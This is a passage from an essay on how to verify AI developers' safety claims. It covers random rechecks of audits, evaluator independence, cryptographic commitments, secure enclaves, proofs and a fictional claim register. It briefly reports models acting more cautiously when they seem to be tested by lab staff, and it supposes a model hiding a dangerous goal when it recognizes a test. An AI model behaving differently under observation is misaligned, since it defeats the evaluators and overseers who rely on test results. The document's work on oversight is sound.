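Late in the second year, the same colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the old system. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The rechecks put only 19% of the plants in that band and found 59% over the limit. If plants had been keeping their emissions just inside the limit, the rechecked readings would have clustered in that band too. The auditors were evidently inventing readings that would pass without attracting attention.

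Across all the pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance. The new system cut such false readings by about 80%. The study's estimates also make it possible to calculate how much a passing result was worth:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
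| Chance that a passing reading was true | 66% | 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors never reported a violation where there was none. Under the old system, a pass raised the regulator's confidence only from 56% to 66%, and about one pass in three was false. The new system reduced that to about one pass in twelve.

The plants under the new system responded by polluting less, and about six months after the last audits their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and most of it was in water pollution. The number of readings within the limit hardly changed. Accurate audits seem to have changed conduct mainly where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but it took severe action in more than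 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit.

The size of the reduction is less certain than its direction. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the reduction, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The new system also did not reduce the share of plants that filed no audit report, which was roughly 30% in both groups.

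### Which parts of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced the reforms as a package, so they can't separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and rechecks. But several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new system. The improvement therefore didn't come from recruiting more honest firms or from higher fees giving auditors more resources.

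Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, and reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped at exactly that point. This is some evidence that the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers didn't randomize the timing, and something else might have changed too. There is also tentative evidence that firms reported more accurately at old-system plants soon after a recheck elsewhere.

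The case for combining random assignment, adequate fees and rechecks rests mostly on logic. An auditor whom nobody rechecks can take a higher fee and still make up the readings. Rechecks are weaker when plants choose their auditors, because auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. And an auditor assigned at random will skip the measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300. They caution that two years may be too short a test, since the recheckers could eventually collude with the auditors.

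### Who finds violations in supply chains

Many companies send auditors to check whether their suppliers follow a code of conduct on matters such as working conditions. Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, summarize their 2016 study of nearly 17,000 such audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when:

- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer;
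- someone on the team had audited that supplier before;
- the team had less experience or training;
- everyone on the team was a man.

*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014) reports that auditors with more training in auditing found significantly more violations, but those with more education did not. For verifiers of AI safety evidence, a doctorate in machine learning may likewise not make up for a lack of practice in finding what a company has left out.

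These patterns are in reported violations, and nobody checked them against the actual number. A returning team may find fewer violations because the factory fixed what the team found last time, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways. The Gujarat study provides stronger evidence because its rechecks measured actual conditions separately. The two studies' findings on payment still point in the same direction.

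### What a random recheck can find

As in the earlier example of an inspector and 20 declarations, a small random sample can expose false claims. How well it works depends on who picks the sample and how many claims are false. Suppose that a developer's safety documents contain 100 checkable claims, such as test dates, scores and model versions, and that 5 of them are false. A rechecker picks 20 at random. The first false claim has an 80 in 100 chance of staying out of the sample, the second then has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. The chance that all five stay out is

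(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The rechecker will therefore find at least one false claim about 68% of the time. If the company picks the 20 claims and knows which ones are false, the chance may be zero, and the company could still announce that an outsider had checked 20 claims and found no errors. Even an honest company would probably offer the claims it could document best, which are the least likely to be wrong.

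Random rechecks are good at exposing habitual carelessness or dishonesty but bad at finding a single lie. If the company in the example made five false claims every year, three yearly samples of 20 would catch at least one 97% of the time. If only one of the 100 claims were false, a single sample would catch it 20% of the time. A reviewer should therefore always check the few claims on which a release decision depends. The rechecker must also be able to recognize a false claim. If they could do so only half the time, the original 68% chance of catching at least one would fall to about 41%.

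The developer has to commit to its claims before the rechecker draws the sample. Otherwise it can correct or withdraw the awkward ones.

### Products that behave differently under test

An independent recheck can still fail if it repeats a test the product can detect. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency issued Volkswagen a notice of violation over software in its diesel cars. The software used signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure to detect an official emissions test, and ran the full emission controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. An honest laboratory could have repeated the official test and passed the cars every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

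Plants in Gujarat had a simpler version of this option, because they knew the date of each audit visit and could run their pollution equipment properly just for that day. This is one reason to make rechecks unannounced.

AI models can behave similarly without being programmed to. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but they matter because evaluators need to know how a model responds to ordinary users.

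Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behavior when it has no sign that anyone is checking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling ordinary conversations doesn't help to anticipate new problems. Sampling real use can expose a model that behaves well only in tests, as road measurements exposed Volkswagen's cars, but it will probably miss a dangerous ability that no user has yet tried to draw out.

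### When the company does the checker's work

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying that a design is safe. These employees act for the FAA but are paid by the manufacturer. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House Transportation Committee's final report, from September 2020, concluded that this delegation had created conflicts of interest and weakened the FAA's oversight. It described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to a wrongly activated flight-control system and considered the result catastrophic. The committee found that some of the delegated employees knew about the test, but found no evidence that they told the FAA.

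Delegation gave the FAA access to expertise it lacked, and this is also the usual argument for letting AI developers assess themselves. But the FAA could know only what Boeing's employees passed on. A similar arrangement for AI would need some checks by people the developer neither employs nor briefs.

The compliance startup Delve helps companies obtain documents such as SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor describes a firm's security controls and which many business customers ask to see. In 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleged in *Delve* that the startup gave clients fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place. The startup also allegedly wrote the audit conclusions itself, in identical reports that supposedly independent auditors then signed.

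Delve disputes the claims and says the reports are similar because they use standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Several clients have said they are moving to competitors. Similar wording can't show whether the claims are true, because honest auditors use templates too. A rechecker could learn much more by picking a few clients at random and asking for the original minutes of the meetings their reports mention.

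### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators

An AI developer can usually choose its evaluators, as plants could under Gujarat's old system. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the evaluators that would work inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues report that evaluation organizations generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from AI companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

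An evaluator such as METR, which takes no money from the leading developers, still depends on them for access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access to future models. For an organization that exists to test the most advanced models, losing access to one of the few companies that make them could be as damaging as losing a major client. Paying evaluators from a central pool wouldn't remove this pressure, but assigning them to developers at random might, because a developer could no longer replace a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one.

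Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, criticizes philanthropic funding of evaluators. He traces connections between AI investors, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support, many of them linked to the effective altruism movement. He asks how readers would feel about an oil-safety group with similar ties to BP and Shell. He also criticizes METR using its own policy, in which METR asks whether a reasonable outsider who knew about a conflict would have "materially less trust in the assessment."

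Bak-Coleman documents ties between AI evaluators and investors, but no altered findings, and he says he is concerned about the structure and how the public perceives it, not anyone's intentions. In Gujarat, everyone involved already suspected the audits were unreliable, but only the rechecks showed how often they were wrong. The evaluators' ties to investors are a good reason to recheck their work, but weak evidence that any particular finding is false. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic over a safety threshold is some evidence of independence, though one disagreement can't settle the question.

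### Who controls access and publication

Companies also influence reviews by deciding what evaluators can see and publish. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September that his company be allowed to redact sensitive or proprietary information but not merely unfavorable findings. Chiodo told Krywko that anyone who reserves the right to redact in a first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety." This objection goes too far, since a report could include details that would help someone steal a model. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, made the more practical objection that companies will redact for political and commercial reasons. An evaluator can limit this problem by disclosing when a redaction affects its conclusions, as METR did in November.

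OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research shows the value of letting a reviewer publicly discuss the limits of its review. Six Apollo employees are to spend four months at OpenAI, looking for signs that its models try to undermine the training or controls meant to keep them safe. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, December 4, 2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. Without the right to discuss such limits, Apollo might have had to publish a cautious result without explaining why it was cautious.

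NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but that OpenAI's pilot program appears much more restrictive. Transluce's part in the pilot lasts six weeks and covers OpenAI's own tests of model behavior, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

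### Staff who move and mix

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organizations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. It requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, but its checklist covers only staff who "simultaneously work for" the company under review or a direct competitor. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this can miss a job that ended last month or one that starts next month. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months.

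Bak-Coleman's examples include a person who worked on METR's November assessment of Anthropic while discussing a job at the company. METR correctly answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the job talks elsewhere, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures, but someone who read only the checklist answer would not learn of them. Bak-Coleman also mentions a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and is credited in METR's May report, which covered OpenAI.

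AEF-1 is also lenient about evaluators' ties to competitors. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now evaluating OpenAI. If Anthropic still owns the stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would let Goodfire continue the evaluation. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. Still, an evaluator in that position could face suspicion whatever it found, because a harsh report on OpenAI would help one of its shareholders.

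Personal relationships are harder to regulate. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of an OpenAI security incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic.

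Working inside a company could strengthen such ties. Edwards calls the practice "an absolute recipe for cultural capture," in which evaluators gradually come to see things as the company does. The supply-chain finding about returning auditors is consistent with her concern. But Chiodo, who shares her concern, also says that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. Giving evaluators deep access for a limited time, then replacing some of the team, could address both concerns. Replacing everyone at once would lose what the team had learned about the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues similarly say that financial auditors need time to learn a client's books and may need assignments longer than a year.

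AI companies and safety officials answer that the research community has always been small, and that people from leading labs are well suited to evaluating models. The community is indeed small. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models. They put METR's staff at about 21 to 50 and Apollo's at about 15 to 20, while the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. Chiodo thinks an audit team should have a counterpart for each role on the development team. Organizations of this size could do that for very few developers.

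### Separating the reviewer from the company

Brundage and colleagues suggest that reviewers could be paid by insurers, by business customers, or from a pool funded by an industry levy or run by a regulator, rather than directly by the developers they review. They don't recommend any one of these options because there is so little evidence, but they wanted progress toward alternatives by the end of 2026. Under the White House accord, each signatory is instead due to hire its own auditor this month.

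Each source of money has drawbacks. Insurers have reason to want accurate audits because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work better for ordinary failures of AI products than for the deeply uncertain dangers of developing new models. An industry body running the pool could favor lenient reviewers, since they would benefit all its members. A regulator's pool would be closest to the Gujarat system, but governments would probably need new laws to make developers contribute and accept the reviewers assigned to them. Proper reviews would also cost more. In Gujarat, the fee was nearly double what plants had been paying.

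A cooling-off period would bar people from reviewing a company they had recently worked for, or from joining one they had recently reviewed. Brundage and colleagues favor cooling-off periods in both cases but recognize that strict ones could exclude many of the few qualified people. They suggest letting a developer's recent employees do narrow technical work on a review without leading it. Lead auditors shouldn't directly own shares in the company under review. That rule could be hard on former employees of private companies, who may not be able to sell their shares quickly.

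Even good rules on payment and staffing need someone to enforce them. Gujarat's old system failed despite certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose an "auditor of auditors," a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB, the US regulator of financial auditors. It would set standards, inspect reviewers' work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. A government would have final approval of its standards, and people from outside both the AI and auditing industries would have significant representation on its board.

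There are several objections to this body:

- Lawmakers would have to give it power over auditors, which could take years. The White House prefers that the industry police itself, according to Curi.
- It would compete with evaluators and developers for the same scarce experts. Brundage and colleagues want it to pay more than a government would, which would make it more expensive.
- Rigid standards could reward good paperwork, as Michael Power warned about auditing in general, while loose ones would let developers shop for lenient reviewers.
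- The industry or a single government could capture it. Brundage and colleagues suggest varied funding and letting several governments appoint its board members.

Oversight could also make auditors too cautious. They are usually much smaller than the developers they review, and a single lawsuit could ruin them. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will refuse to examine the riskiest systems, so they propose legal protection for those who work in good faith and follow accepted practice. The protection would need limits, or it might leave neither the developer nor a careless auditor liable for harm that the audit should have prevented.

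An auditor of auditors might also need checking, but it wouldn't have to repeat every review, just as the colleges in Gujarat didn't remeasure every reading. It could pick a few reviews at random and have a different evaluator redo parts of them with the same access. Developers and evaluators could start doing this without waiting for a law. An outsider would have to choose which parts to redo, and each developer would have to agree in advance to admit a second evaluator that it hadn't picked.

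## Records that show which claims were checked

A second evaluator can redo part of a review only if the first one kept good records. The second evaluator needs the same questions and the same version of the model, and must know that nobody has altered the original results. Cryptography and specialized chips can provide much of this, sometimes without revealing the questions or the model. Such records can establish which test someone ran on which model, but not whether it was the right test.

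### Hashes that fix a plan in advance

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, the file's hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches. A developer can use this to commit to a test plan without revealing it:

1. The developer writes down the test, the model version and the score that would count as dangerous.
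2. It adds a long random number to the file, computes the hash and publishes it where outsiders can record the date.
3. It runs the test.
4. It shows the file to the public or a reviewer, who recomputes the hash and compares the two.

If the hashes match, the plan existed on the date of publication, and the developer can't have changed the danger threshold since. This would help address a gap that Reed, McCaslin and Righetti found in three companies' reports, none of which stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusion.

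The random number is needed because the contents of some files are easy to guess. A score between 0.00 and 1.00 has only 101 possible values, so without the random number anyone could hash all 101 and find the one that matches.

A matching hash doesn't show that the developer followed the plan or had only one plan. A developer could publish the hashes of ten plans with ten different thresholds, then reveal the plan that suits the result. A reviewer can prevent this by requiring the developer to number its plans and eventually reveal all of them. The developer could also have run the test before it published the hash, so the reviewer needs computing logs to establish when the test ran.

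At least one leading developer, Anthropic, already publishes hashes, though for a different purpose. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, over 99% of the software flaws the model had found were unpatched, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Describing the flaws would have helped attackers, so Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to the details and promised to reveal the details once the flaws were patched. It also lists hashes in a public ledger of the flaws it has disclosed. The same method would work for safety test plans and would cost almost nothing.

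### Logs that expose later changes

In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone alters entry 200 in a log of 500 entries, its hash changes and no longer matches the one in entry 201. To hide the change, the forger has to rewrite entries 201 through 500, which a computer can do in seconds. But outsiders who kept a copy of the latest hash can detect the forgery, because the rewritten log would end in a different hash.

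The developer also signs each entry with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which makes it hard for the developer to later deny writing the entry.

Such a log shows that nobody has changed or removed an entry since outsiders copied the hash, but not that the entries were true or that the developer recorded everything. A developer could record only its most reassuring test run, and the log would still pass this check. Leaving out runs is harder if the computers that run the tests write the entries automatically, before anyone has seen a score, and if a reviewer compares the log with the computing bills. Staff could still run a test on a machine outside the system.

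Web browsers already rely on public logs of this kind to catch wrongly issued security certificates. For AI safety tests, such logs are still mostly a proposal.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Hashes and logs depend on the developer to enter accurate information. A secure enclave reduces that dependence. It is a sealed part of a computer, and the chip encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also holds a secret key from its manufacturer, which it uses to sign a record, called an attestation, of the software in the enclave.

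In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe how an auditor could test a model this way:

1. The enclave starts from published software and creates fresh encryption keys. The chip signs a record of the software's hash and the public key.
2. The developer and the auditor each compare the hash with the one they expect, and check the signature against the manufacturer's public key.
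3. The developer encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the test code and questions, so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result.
5. The chip signs a second record that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions. The enclave publishes this record in a public log.

A customer could later use the model through another enclave, which would run only a model whose hash matched the tested model's. This would prevent a company from testing one model and secretly serving another.

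The team built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips, and tested a small, 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics chip. The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the plain processor and 48 times as much as the graphics chip. The paper's headline figure is lower, at 21.7 times, because it compares the plain processor with the graphics chip. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the graphics chip.

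The team had to compress the model because memory was limited. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. The signed result was accurate for the compressed model but a poor estimate of the uncompressed model's accuracy. The design includes a signed record that the compressed version came from the uncompressed one, but this doesn't show that the two behave alike.

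Newer graphics chips have built-in enclaves, which remove most of the overhead. Google DeepMind's August 2026 announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum), describes what the company calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary "frontier class" model. The nonprofit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the benchmark organization MLCommons that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test on harmful content. Google couldn't read the questions or the answers, and the testers couldn't see the model's weights.

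The pilot's technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), puts the computing overhead below 5%, citing Nvidia. The main burden is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review.

A leading developer has used secure hardware to let outsiders test Flash Lite, one of its commercial models. Flash Lite is small, though, and the largest models need many linked chips, which Trask and colleagues describe as the next step. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

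Google employs half of the technical report's authors, but they are open about what the testers still had to take on trust:

- Under the design, either side can hide parts of its code if software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved public functions, which can't send data out. Google found it too hard to rebuild Flash Lite this way, so AVERI couldn't inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
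- Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system from its public source code and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys. Without such a rebuild, a hash shows that the software is fixed but not which software it is.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't conspire against them. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's developer, so AVERI had to rely on the company it was testing more than it would have with a separate provider.

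Software in an enclave can also have ordinary security flaws. In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits reports finding 28 problems in a system that processes WhatsApp messages in enclaves. Eight were serious and might have let attackers bypass the system's privacy protections. An evaluator that relies on an enclave therefore also needs someone to audit the enclave's software. Common requirements may follow, since the US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined, the nonprofit that wrote the pilot's software, on research to inform voluntary standards.

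### Proofs about what a model computed

A zero-knowledge proof shows that someone carried out a computation correctly but does not reveal the secret data they used. It relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker. An AI company would first publish a commitment to its model's weights. It could then attach a proof to an answer, showing that those weights produced it from a given input.

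*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the main steps. The company turns the model's arithmetic into a long list of equations, commits to every intermediate value, and answers random challenges about them. Much of this arithmetic is adding up products, and a method called sumcheck can verify these sums in rounds. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a million terms (2²⁰) takes 20 rounds. A company that used false values would almost certainly fail one of the challenges.

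Anyone can check a finished proof within seconds, but producing one is slow. One system that Xia and colleagues reviewed took more than 13 minutes to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a 13-billion-parameter model. Newer systems can handle much larger models. *Sable* (2026) describes FlashProve, an Anthropic system that proves answers from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 16 billion of its roughly 400 billion parameters for each token.

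FlashProve still takes a lot of computing time. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time per chip at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary eight-chip server takes to process the prompt. FlashProve also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic. Commercial servers use faster arithmetic with slightly different rounding, so the proof covers a close copy of the model customers use.

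Song's system is meant to prove what a server ran by checking random samples of its computation. At the default setting, a company could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that tolerance to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and the work about 6.6 times. The default would catch a company that secretly used a much cheaper model for a whole answer, but not one that skipped a smaller share of the computation.

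*zkLLMPoT* (2026) is the approach closest to a safety test. A developer commits to a model's weights and proves that they reach a claimed score on given test passages, while the auditor learns nothing else about the weights. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the steps the method covers took 131 seconds for one 512-token passage. At that speed, 2,000 passages would occupy one chip for about three days, which is tolerable for a single audit but too slow for every customer's request.

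These systems have been demonstrated on openly available models, not used to record safety tests on the leading companies' own models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) rated proofs of model answers as needing further research, meaning they are roughly five to ten years away. None of the four vendors in the study offered them. FlashProve's results with a large model suggest this estimate may be too pessimistic.

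### What these records can't settle

Anthropic would still have doubts about what its test of DNA-screening evasion measures even if it had used all these methods. Experts have to judge whether a test is relevant and what score should count as dangerous.

Secrecy can make it harder to judge whether a test's questions were any good. In a double-blind test, neither the developer nor the public can see the questions, so readers have to rely on the evaluator or on another expert who has seen them.

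Secure hardware also doesn't change how a model responds to a test. If a model hides a dangerous goal because it recognizes the test, the chip will sign an accurate record of the model's good behavior. But an enclave could help by letting outsiders study a model's internal activity without getting a copy of its weights. Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to have this kind of access.

### Risk manifests

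A system card may rest on dozens of tests, each with its own records. *Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting these records in an AI risk manifest, a file with fixed fields that both people and computers can read. The paper compares the manifest to a software bill of materials, which lists a program's components. Such lists became common after the US government began to require them from suppliers.

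The worked example is a hypothetical tool that helps recruiters sort résumés. The manifest gives the model's hash, its intended use, the sources of its training data, its test scores and a plan for monitoring it. It also gives the hashes of an internal audit and an outside report, and the company signs the whole file. An auditor who obtains the outside report can recompute its hash to confirm that it is the report the company listed. Other auditors can publish signed statements that refer to the same files, so readers can compare the auditors' findings.

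Wasi and colleagues distinguish integrity from truthfulness. A signature can show that nobody has changed a score since the company signed it, but not that the company tested the model fairly. They want independent auditors to rerun tests on the same data, although their example identifies the test data only by name, not by hash. They concede that false inputs would still be possible, and that manifests could become compliance theater without outside checks. They argue that manifests make false statements riskier for a company, because others can prove who made a signed statement and that it hasn't changed.

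The example also fails to record who measured the difference between the sexes on one fairness metric (0.04, below the limit of 0.05) or whether the outside report covered it. The two audits appear in a separate part of the file with no link to any particular score, so a reader could easily assume that an outsider had checked all the scores.

Song handles individual claims better. He tags every technical claim in *FlashProve-Next* as, for example, a written proof, a computer-checked proof, a measurement on a named machine, an estimate, an assumption or an open question, so readers can tell what kind of support it has. But he assigned the tags himself, so they don't show whether anyone else has checked the work.

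### A register of claims

A claim register is a proposed table, published with a system card, that would list the evidence for each important claim together with who checked it. Reporting checklists and auditors' files already contain many of the same details.

Suppose that Pellworth, a fictional developer, wants to release a model called Osprey 2.1. The model knows enough biology to be dangerous, so Pellworth relies on a filter to block certain requests. It concludes that the public can't get serious help with a biological weapon from Osprey. The conclusion needs four claims, all invented here:

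| | Same system | Filter test | Attack test | Unfiltered access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact wording | "The public service runs the weights and filter that the evaluator tested." | "The filter blocked at least 98% of 2,000 dangerous biology requests." | "Ten specialists tried for 300 hours and found no reliable way past the filter." | "Nobody outside Pellworth can use Osprey 2.1 without the filter." |
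| Evidence | Hashes signed by the servers' chips | Requests, answers and scores | Logs of every attempt | A statement signed by the head of product |
| Who produced it | Pellworth's servers | The outside evaluator | A security firm that Pellworth hired and instructed | Pellworth |
| Who checked it | The evaluator | A second laboratory | The evaluator | Nobody |
| How | Compared hashes on three unannounced dates | Regraded 200 random answers | Read the logs and repeated the 20 most promising attacks | No check |
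| With what access | Signed records from all public servers | All requests and answers | Full logs and the filtered model | None |
| Version | Osprey 2.1, filter 8 | Osprey 2.1, filter 8 | Osprey 2.1, filter 7 | Osprey 2.1, all filters |
| Expires | When the weights or filter change | When the weights or filter change | After six months or a major change to the filter | After 90 days or when a new partner gets access |
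| What would show it false | A public server with a different hash | More than 40 requests that got through | An attack in the logs that works most of the time | An outside account with the filter off |

The only support for the claim about unfiltered access is Pellworth's own statement. In a system card, it could appear in the same paragraph as the other three claims and sound just as certain. The register shows that nobody has checked it, and the last row shows how someone could. An evaluator with access to Pellworth's account records might settle the question in a few days.

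The other entries also contain warnings. The security firm worked under Pellworth's instructions, so its logs are first-party evidence in ISO/IEC's terms, even though the evaluator later repeated some of the attacks. The firm attacked version 7 of the filter, but the public service runs version 8. The evaluator may have good reasons to consider the change minor, but readers can see the difference and lower their confidence.

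Expiry conditions are necessary because AI systems change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Software could detect a changed hash immediately and mark the claim as out of date. A person, preferably one who doesn't work for Pellworth, has to decide whether a change to the filter is major.

**Labels and box-ticking.** An evidence status label could summarize each entry, in increasing order of strength:

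- company's word;
- checked by an outsider from the company's records;
- repeated by an outsider.

This order follows the financial auditors' rule that evidence they obtain directly is better than evidence from the company. It is only a rough guide, because a careful review of complete records can be more informative than an outsider repeating a poor test.

Companies could pursue good labels for their own sake. Pellworth might break easy facts into many small claims and announce that outsiders had verified 96 out of 100, even though the most important claim was among the four they hadn't verified. To make this harder, the evaluator should choose which claims go into the register, and any entry that doesn't name an outside checker should automatically be labeled "company's word". Random rechecks could cover both the entries and the tests behind them. These measures don't guarantee good judgment,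 and an evaluator who wants to please the company can still fill in all nine fields with weak evidence.

A long system card may contain 200 factual claims. If each register entry took two hours to write, a full register would take 400 hours, or ten working weeks for one person. A register limited to 15 claims on which the release depends would take 30 hours. Evaluators already know most of the details, including what access they had and which version they tested. The checks would take far longer than the register, but the register would help a company decide which ones to pay for.

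A claim's wording and the name of its checker are seldom secret, but a description of a successful attack may need to stay secret. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted report and giving the full one to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. A register could work the same way, since even a heavily redacted entry can state whether an outsider checked the claim. If the register also published a hash of the full entry, a regulator could confirm that its copy is the document the public entry refers to, and the company couldn't give its board a different version without risking discovery.

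Safety frameworks describe measures that developers "intend to implement", as Bengio and colleagues put it. Nobody can verify today that Pellworth will delay its next model if a test shows the model is dangerous. The register should label this commitment a promise and name the event that will make it checkable, such as the next test result above the threshold. After that event, the promise becomes a claim about what Pellworth did, and an evaluator can compare the test and release dates. Until then, Pellworth's record of keeping earlier promises is the best evidence available.

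Some statements have no event that would show them false. If Pellworth writes that it "will always put safety first", nobody can fill in the row for such an event, and readers should give the statement little weight. A claim that Osprey has no hidden goals, by contrast, is either true or false now. But no current test of behavior can rule such goals out, so the register should label this claim as fragile even if an evaluator has run many tests.

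### From separate claims to a conclusion

A register shows how well the evidence supports each claim, but not whether the claims justify the conclusion. A safety case does the second job. Safety cases often use a structure called claims, arguments and evidence. For Osprey it would look like this:

- **Main claim:** the public can't get serious help with a biological weapon from Osprey 2.1.
- **Argument:** people can get such help only through the public service or an unfiltered version. The filter stops them in the first case, and nobody outside Pellworth has access in the second.
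- **Supporting claims and evidence:** the four entries in the register.

A reviewer needs both documents, because a safety case can present a convincing argument without showing who checked the evidence, and four well-supported claims in a register can still fail to establish the conclusion. The argument in this example leaves out the possibility that thieves might steal the model's weights and give them to others. It also depends on the assumption that if ten specialists found no reliable way past the filter, thousands of users won't find one either. A reviewer has to challenge this omission and this assumption even if every entry in the register is correct.

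Suppose that a reader accepts the argument and, after studying the register, gives the claims these probabilities of being true:

- same system: 0.95;
- filter test: 0.95;
- attack test: 0.90;
- unfiltered access: 0.70.

The conclusion needs all four. If they are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't affect the chance of another, the probability that all four are true is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 0.57

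They may not be independent. The same careless team at Pellworth might have set up the servers and handed out unfiltered accounts, in which case two claims could easily be false together. The reader can still put limits on the answer. Imagine 100 companies in Pellworth's position. The four claims would be false at 5, 5, 10 and 30 of them. If no company had more than one false claim, 50 companies would have a false claim and 50 would have none. If the false claims overlapped as much as possible, they would all fall among the same 30 companies, which would leave 70 with none. The probability that all four claims are true is therefore between

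1 − (0.05 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30) = 0.50

and 0.70, the probability of the least certain claim.

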